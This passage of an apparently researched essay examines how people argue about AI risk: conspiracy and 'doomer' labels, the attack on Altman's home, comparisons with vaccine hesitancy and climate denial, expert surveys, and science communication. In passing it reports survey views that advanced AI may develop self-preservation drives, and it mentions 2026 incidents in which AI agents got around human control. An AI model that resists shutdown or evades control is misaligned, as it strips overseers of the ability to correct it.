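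The network is less convincing when it includes people on opposing sides. Bareis and colleagues list Marc Andreessen among longtermist figures and say that his ties to Peter Thiel and Vice President Vance helped bring existential risk into American policymaking. But Andreessen is a major funder of Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation. A theory that puts people who warn of extinction in the same movement as people who fund efforts to defeat them can't explain what either group wants. Advance's *AI Apocalypse as a Business Model*, a popular version of the charge, calls the story of AI "almost religious". Even if that describes some believers accurately, it doesn't show that their belief is false.

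An interest is documented when outsiders can confirm it from donations, share sales or lobbying records. A conspiracy theory adds a secret plan, and its supporters often treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the plotters hid it well. Real conspiracies do occur, and historians know about the Plaza Hotel meeting from records. Kayser-Bril wonders whether AI executives held a similar meeting in 2023, but thinks it more likely that they each saw how useful the story was, which would not require a conspiracy. The same standard applies to President Trump's description of the calls for AI oversight as a conspiracy. The people making those calls had published their demands.

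A little research has examined whether people drawn to conspiracy theories think differently about AI. In 2024 the psychologist Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* that people more prone to such beliefs had more negative attitudes to AI. They measured general attitudes, not belief in catastrophe. Someone prone to conspiracy beliefs might think that AI companies are hiding a deadly danger or that they invented it to raise money, so the finding doesn't discredit either side.

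### "Doomer" and the attack on Altman's home

Before critics applied the word "doomer" to AI, people used it for those who expected society to collapse from oil shortages or climate change. After the pause letter of 2023, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* used it as an accusation, describing doomers as people with "no evidence and no nuance" who wanted only to attack a new technology. Most of the letter's signatories who explained their views to Struckman and Kupiec did not expect an apocalypse. By September 2026 the word was so familiar that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, listed "doomerism" with hype and regulatory capture among the accusations against Anthropic.

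Many of the best-known people called "doomers" don't expect doom. According to Axios, Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Musk has gone as high as 20. Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". All three therefore think catastrophe is unlikely. Yudkowsky, who does expect it, gets the same label. A listener who hears only "doomer" can't tell whether the person described wants safety tests or a worldwide halt, and may assume the more extreme position. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters. A simple test would be to attribute the same warning to "an AI researcher" for half the participants and to "an AI doomer" for the rest.

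On 10 April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. A Financial Times column, republished in The Irish Times as *AI has an awful image problem*, reports that police arrested a 20-year-old and federal officials said he had an "anti-AI document" warning of human extinction. If the officials are right, fear of extinction was probably part of his motive, and people who warn about AI have good reason to consider how an unstable listener might take their warnings.

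Some coverage connected the attack to the much larger group of people who distrust AI. The column listed worries about jobs, children and data centres, then described the attack as distrust of AI spilling over into violence. The headline of *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) added that the sentiment was "starting to turn violent". But a sentiment that most Americans share in some form can't explain why one man attacked a house. If a third of American adults see a high risk of extinction, as the ABC News poll found, that is roughly 90 million people, almost none of whom have attacked anyone. The attack is also no evidence about whether their fear is justified. Anyone who treats that fear as a mark of extremism would have to count Altman, the victim, as an extremist too, because he signed the extinction statement.

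## Comparisons with vaccine hesitancy and climate denial

People who argue about AI often compare their opponents to those who reject vaccines or deny climate change. Someone who worries about AI can seem to reject science in the first comparison and defend it in the second. People who refuse to use AI or fear it can look like opponents of vaccines, because both groups reject a product that its supporters call safe and useful. But those who fear AI because leading researchers have warned about it also resemble people who listen to climate scientists, and those who dismiss the warnings resemble climate deniers.

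The Manila Times (2026) likens wariness of AI to falling confidence in vaccines. It reports that 40 percent of Americans considered vaccination "extremely important" in 2024, down from 64 percent in 2001. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* compares doubt about AI's dangers with the doubts about climate science that delayed action on warming. Other writers use "denial" for doubt about AI's abilities, which is different from doubt about its dangers and needs different evidence.

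The vaccine comparison is confusing partly because a vaccine is both a new technology and a precaution. If AI is the vaccine, the hesitant are people who won't use it. If AI is the disease, the vaccine is something like mandatory safety testing, and the hesitant are people who see no need for it.

### Confidence, complacency and convenience

A World Health Organization (WHO) working group defined vaccine hesitancy as delaying or refusing available vaccines. *What influences vaccine acceptance* (SAGE Vaccine Hesitancy Working Group, 2013) sums up the three main causes the group named as not trusting the vaccine or its provider (confidence), not seeing a need for it (complacency) and poor access (convenience). The group also counted people who accept every vaccine but remain concerned about them as hesitant, so hesitancy doesn't necessarily mean refusal.

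Of the factors used to explain vaccine hesitancy, confidence applies best to AI. *Beyond confidence* (Betsch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) quotes a fuller definition of confidence that covers trust in the vaccine, in the health services that deliver it and in the motives of the policymakers who recommend it. Americans similarly doubt AI products, the companies behind them and the government. They also rate AI scientists as less trustworthy than climate scientists. But a vaccine normally reaches the public after trials with thousands of volunteers and approval by a regulator that doesn't sell it. No American regulator approves chatbots in this way, so people who distrust a chatbot are mostly doubting its maker's claims. Some of this distrust is also warranted, since chatbots do invent facts.

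Lack of confidence doesn't explain every refusal either. A Georgia Tech article on "AI veganism" compares people who avoid AI to people who avoid animal products, and describes objections to the use of creators' work and to AI's demand for electricity and water. Someone with those objections might trust a chatbot's answers completely. Veganism is a better comparison for them than vaccine hesitancy, because they are trying to avoid harm to others rather than to themselves.

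The working group defines complacency as thinking that the disease is unlikely to hurt you and the vaccine is unnecessary. The concept fits attitudes toward AI precautions better than it fits not using AI, because precautions, like vaccines, are meant to prevent harm. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible has no reason to want safety tests, just as someone who has never seen measles may not see the point of a measles vaccine. Most Americans aren't complacent in this sense. They say they are concerned about AI and want safety rules, but they rank other issues higher when they vote.

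Convenience covers price, distance, and whether people can understand what is on offer. Betsch and colleagues prefer the word "constraints", because "convenience" suggests that parents can't be bothered when the obstacle may be a health service that is hard to reach. AI is often easier to use than to avoid, unlike a vaccine, which takes an appointment. Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot for free, and avoiding AI takes effort once an employer or a search engine has added it. Voters who want precautions do face constraints, since they can vote against a local data centre but have no comparable way to demand that a company test a model.

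Betsch and colleagues added two causes to the list. One is calculation, or searching extensively for information, which often goes with more hesitancy because people who search a lot find a lot of criticism. The other is collective responsibility, the willingness to get vaccinated to protect others. People who lack it can free-ride when nearly everyone else is immune, avoiding both the disease and the injection. Free-riding describes AI companies fairly well, though it has no clear equivalent for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot. A company that delays a model to test it pays the whole cost of the delay, while the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to everyone, including competitors that didn't wait.

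The comparison is useful for understanding trust, but it treats a dispute about what AI companies should do as a question about what is wrong with people who are hesitant about AI.

### The charge of "AI denial"

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman makes the fullest case for the climate comparison in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. He argues that liberals, academics and journalists now treat the threat of AI as the American right treated climate change. He accuses both groups of giving up each claim once the evidence refutes it and switching to another.

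| Climate deniers, according to Bregman | AI deniers, according to Bregman |
|---|---|
| The climate isn't warming | AI is only autocomplete |
| It is warming, but humans aren't the cause | AI can mimic, but it will never reason |
| Humans are the cause, but it won't be so bad | AI passes tests, but no serious business uses it |
| It is bad, but fixing it costs too much | Businesses use it, but it is all a bubble |

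Bregman is right about the first two rows on the AI side, as AI's solutions to open mathematical problems show. He also corrects the popular statistic that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots fail. He says the figure includes the 80 percent of companies that never ran a pilot. If only 20 percent of companies tried and 5 percent of all companies succeeded, a quarter of those that tried succeeded.

The accusation of moving the goalposts is harder to prove, because it requires the same people to have made each claim in turn, and Bregman mostly quotes different people. The linguist Noam Chomsky denied that AI can think, for example, while other critics doubt that AI companies will make money. Bregman himself thinks that some of these companies are overvalued and that OpenAI is particularly vulnerable. He also accepts several of the critics' complaints, including biased training data, high energy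 use and large amounts of worthless AI-generated text.

Bregman's equivalent of the famous graph of carbon dioxide comes from METR, a research group that measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. His figures rise from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. He says the length now doubles every three months, though his figures for the whole period imply a doubling roughly every four or five months, which is still very fast. But carbon dioxide traps heat through well-understood physics, so a rising line on that graph means more warming. Completing longer coding tasks shows that AI is more capable, but showing that it is dangerous takes a separate argument. Bregman offers several, including that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, that it can find and exploit weaknesses in power grids and water systems, and that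 it could free its owners from needing workers or voters. A person could accept his graph and still question how dangerous these possibilities make AI.

Bregman's claim about the left also describes voters poorly. By September 2026, liberals were more worried than conservatives that AI might end humanity. Bregman seems to have written before then, but Democrats were already as concerned about AI as Republicans in June 2025. His claim more plausibly describes some left-leaning writers.

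Bregman calls a moratorium "the left's version of climate denial", because data centres banned in California would go to Texas, and those banned in Texas would go to Abu Dhabi. This may be a good objection to a moratorium, but the word "denial" doesn't fit. Many people who want to halt AI development expect AI to become extremely powerful, so calling them deniers is like calling someone a climate denier for wanting to ban coal.

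In VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs an AI company, argues that people call AI a bubble because they can't bear to lose their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth. He describes this denial as the first stage of grief. Rosenberg says he has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade, so he isn't simply promoting the technology. But a critic could say just as confidently that his customers deny AI's dangers because they can't bear to miss out on the profits, and neither explanation shows who is right about AI.

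Some of his evidence is also ambiguous. He cites a survey in which 85 percent of organisations had increased their spending on AI in 2025, but spending also rises in a bubble. He also reports that 20 percent of organisations already get tangible value from generative AI, which means that 80 percent apparently do not.

In January 2026, Emily Bender, a linguist who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot", answered another version of Rosenberg's essay in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (Bender, 2026). She argues that the label lets AI's supporters dismiss their opponents as frightened, ill-informed or given to wishful thinking. She says these opponents instead reject the premises that AI is a single coherent thing, that it is inevitable and that it will bring unlimited productivity. She wants to discuss who profits from these systems, whose work they use and how laws on data and labour could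 restrain the companies. The teachers, artists and union organisers she mentions are taking part in a different debate about AI from the one Rosenberg wants.

This is a good answer to the charge that such people have opted out of the debate, but it is less convincing on questions of fact. The business professor Ethan Mollick had asked critics to put AI through the hardest tests they could, and Bender replied that it wasn't her job to do the companies' testing for them. She has no obligation to do it, and nobody needs to test a chatbot to object to how its maker treats workers. But a critic who also says that AI doesn't work needs recent evidence from somewhere.

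"Denial" suits a person who rejects documented results, such as a proof that mathematicians have checked, but not one who dislikes what AI companies do or disagrees with a forecast. Mounk stretches the word when he applies it to the view that AI will have little economic impact, since he acknowledges that some distinguished economists expect the job market to change very little.

### Whether there is an expert consensus to deny

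Climate deniers reject a conclusion that nearly all specialists accept. Several studies have found that 97 percent or more of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Medical bodies around the world agree that routine childhood vaccines are safe and effective. To accuse someone of denying AI's dangers in the same sense, one would have to show that AI specialists agree about them.

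AI experts agree on some points. Field surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 17 percent said that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 42 percent said that human-level AI, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43 percent said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, because someone may think a 1 percent risk deserves serious work and that talk of 50 percent is absurd.

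Field found that the experts' answers formed two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people control, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

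| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These figures come from a small and possibly unusual group. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent replied. No more than about ten were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents got around human control, which may have changed some experts' minds about the off switch.

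Larger surveys also show disagreement. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5 percent, but roughly 40 percent of the researchers gave a catastrophic outcome a chance of more than 10 percent. Climate scientists don't disagree this much about whether humans are warming the planet.

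A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), appears at first to show a consensus. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was rated highest, at 21.5 percent. Assuming practical safeguards were in place, they still put five risks above 10 percent and none below 5 percent.

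But "catastrophe" here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, about what the United States spent preparing for Y2K. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore count. The experts were not estimating the chance of extinction from AI, which a forecasting tournament cited by Saeri and colleagues put at roughly 3 percent this century. The panel's averages also hide how far the experts disagreed, and Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. A Delphi panel consists of people chosen for their knowledge of a subject, so it can't show what proportion of all AI researchers share its view.

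These surveys are evidence of a consensus that AI poses serious risks and that researchers should work on them, but not of a consensus on how likely extinction is. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or quite likely, is therefore not denying a scientific consensus. This disagreement doesn't make the risk small, and it can be a reason for caution, as it would be if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse.

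### Why giving people information often fails

According to the deficit model, the public rejects expert conclusions because it lacks information, and teaching people the facts will persuade them. Social scientists coined the term to criticise the idea. Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts were only slightly more favourable to science. In a 2012 study of 1,540 Americans, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that people who scored higher in science and maths were, if anything, slightly less worried about climate change. Among high scorers, people with opposing cultural values also disagreed more about climate change, perhaps because knowledge helps people defend what their side believes.

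Correcting a false belief may not change what people do. In 2014, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,759 American parents, some of whom read one of four messages in favour of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A text explaining that the vaccine doesn't cause autism convinced some parents of that fact. Yet none of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child, and the parents who had disliked vaccines most became less willing after reading the text about autism. Later studies have rarely found that corrections backfire in this way, but they have often found that corrections change beliefs without changing decisions.

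Both sides of the AI debate still rely on the deficit model, which attributes disagreement to a lack of knowledge. Bregman wants to shake sceptics and ask whether they have actually used AI. Field suggests that experts may doubt the danger because they haven't read the research on AI safety. Of the experts surveyed, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual term for Omohundro's argument about AI protecting itself, or knew only the name. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people) fairly well, 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

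But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and safety researchers learn these terms at work. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also explained only about 5 percent of the differences in whether experts thought the risks were overstated. Field's reading experiment counts against the deficit model too. Experts read either an ordinary news article about AI or one of three warnings, including a dramatic account of the near future, and responded in much the same way whichever text they read. One complained that a text naively extended a line on a graph, which is also a possible objection to Bregman's use of METR's figures. Teaching experts the vocabulary of AI safety may not persuade them if they find its forecasts unconvincing.

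Consensus messaging, a more modest approach, tells people how many experts agree instead of explaining the evidence. A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. The messages raised people's estimates of expert agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the facts by only 0.12. An effect of 0.12 means that the average person who saw the message believed the facts more strongly than about 55 percent of those who didn't see it. In a later experiment on climate change with 10,527 people in 27 countries, such a message slightly strengthened people's beliefs but did not directly increase their support for public action.

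Telling people what experts think can do more when they badly misjudge it and the decision is simple. In the Czech Republic, a survey of 9,650 doctors found that 90 percent trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50 percent. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told randomly chosen members of the public the true figure. Vaccination in that group rose by about 4 percentage points, and the effect persisted over nine months.

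A campaign about AI risk couldn't easily copy this. In Field's survey, 77 percent of experts thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought those risks are overstated. People who heard only one of these figures would get the wrong idea of what experts believe. An honest message would have to include the disagreement, so it might persuade fewer people. Warnings from famous people may not help much either, since those from famous company heads didn't move conservatives in the Engagious focus groups.

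Campaigners can also warn people about misleading arguments before they meet them. Psychologists call this inoculation, because a weak dose of the argument is supposed to build resistance. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested it on climate change in 2017 with 2,167 Americans. Telling people about the scientific consensus raised their estimates of how many scientists agree by about 20 points. Nearly all of the gain disappeared if they then saw a petition in which more than 31,000 supposed scientists rejected the consensus. A short warning that some groups use misleading tactics preserved 6.5 points of the gain, and a detailed account of the petition's flaws preserved 13. Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas found a similar result for vaccines. Reading arguments against vaccine conspiracy theories made people more willing to vaccinate an imaginary child if the arguments came before the theories,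 but not if they came afterwards.

It is unclear how well inoculation would work for AI, and who should decide which arguments are misleading. The 2023 pause letter has more than 31,000 signatures, many from people who don't study AI. A general warning about long lists of signatories would make people trust that letter less, whether or not its concerns were justified. Campaigners could more safely warn people about specific errors that both sides should recognise, such as quoting experts' estimates for $100 billion in losses as if they were estimates for extinction.

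### Distrust without rejecting science

French researchers have long objected to treating vaccine hesitancy as hostility to science. Peretti-Watel, Larson and colleagues (2015), in *Vaccine Hesitancy*, call the term a "catchall category" because it covers both people who forget an appointment and people who spend weeks reading about a vaccine. They also reject the usual view that hesitant people fall midway between "anti-vaccine" and "pro-vaccine". A parent who accepts one vaccine and refuses another isn't half opposed to vaccination, just as a voter who chooses a left-wing mayor and a right-wing president isn't necessarily a centrist.

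Instead of the line, they propose measuring separately how actively people take charge of their own health and how much they trust health authorities. People who take charge of their health but distrust the authorities may be well educated, and often doubt officials and drug companies more than the vaccines themselves. In an annual French survey, only 38 percent of respondents believed that the authorities' actions during the 2009 swine flu epidemic were meant to keep them safe. Encouraging active but distrustful people to inform themselves could make them more hesitant.

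Jeremy Ward, who co-wrote the paper, later applied its argument to COVID-19. *Que nous disent les réticences du public à l'égard des vaccins* (Ward, 2022) reports that about 22 percent of French people were unfavourable to vaccines in general, but only about 2 percent rejected all of them. The share unwilling to have a COVID-19 vaccine passed 50 percent in late 2020, when even mainstream specialists were discussing uncertainties in public. By mid-2021, after more studies had confirmed that the vaccines worked, 80 to 85 percent intended to be vaccinated or already had been. Ward therefore thinks comparing hesitancy to climate denial is misleading. He thinks hesitant people idealise science as free of money and politics, and reject a recommendation when they believe either has corrupted it.

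This account fits many people who are wary of AI. They may respect computer science and still doubt a company that tests its own product and profits from selling it. Independent tests might answer that doubt, but lessons on how language models work wouldn't. Attitudes to AI also depend on what it is used for, much as French attitudes to vaccination depended on the particular vaccine, so "anti-AI" is probably as crude a label as "anti-vaccine".

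People who warn of catastrophe should apply the same reasoning to those who doubt them. A sceptic who has heard that wealthy donors fund AI safety research, or that heads of AI companies use fear to sell their products, may suspect that money has distorted the science. That suspicion may be unfair to some researchers, but it isn't a rejection of science, and calling the sceptic a denier gives them no reason to drop it. Someone who warns about AI could answer it better by disclosing who funded the work and citing critics of the industry who share the concern.

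However, a respectable motive doesn't make a belief true. Parents who refused the measles vaccine because they distrusted drug companies were still wrong if they thought the vaccine caused autism, and their children could still catch measles. Similarly, someone may have good reasons to distrust OpenAI and still be wrong about what its models can do.

Ward also warns against inferring attitudes from behaviour. Many people in France got vaccinated despite their doubts in 2021, when the country began to require proof of vaccination, a recent negative test or past infection to enter many public places. Others had no objection but didn't get vaccinated because they had little contact with the health system. Millions of people may likewise use AI because an employer expects it, so its spread doesn't prove that they trust it.
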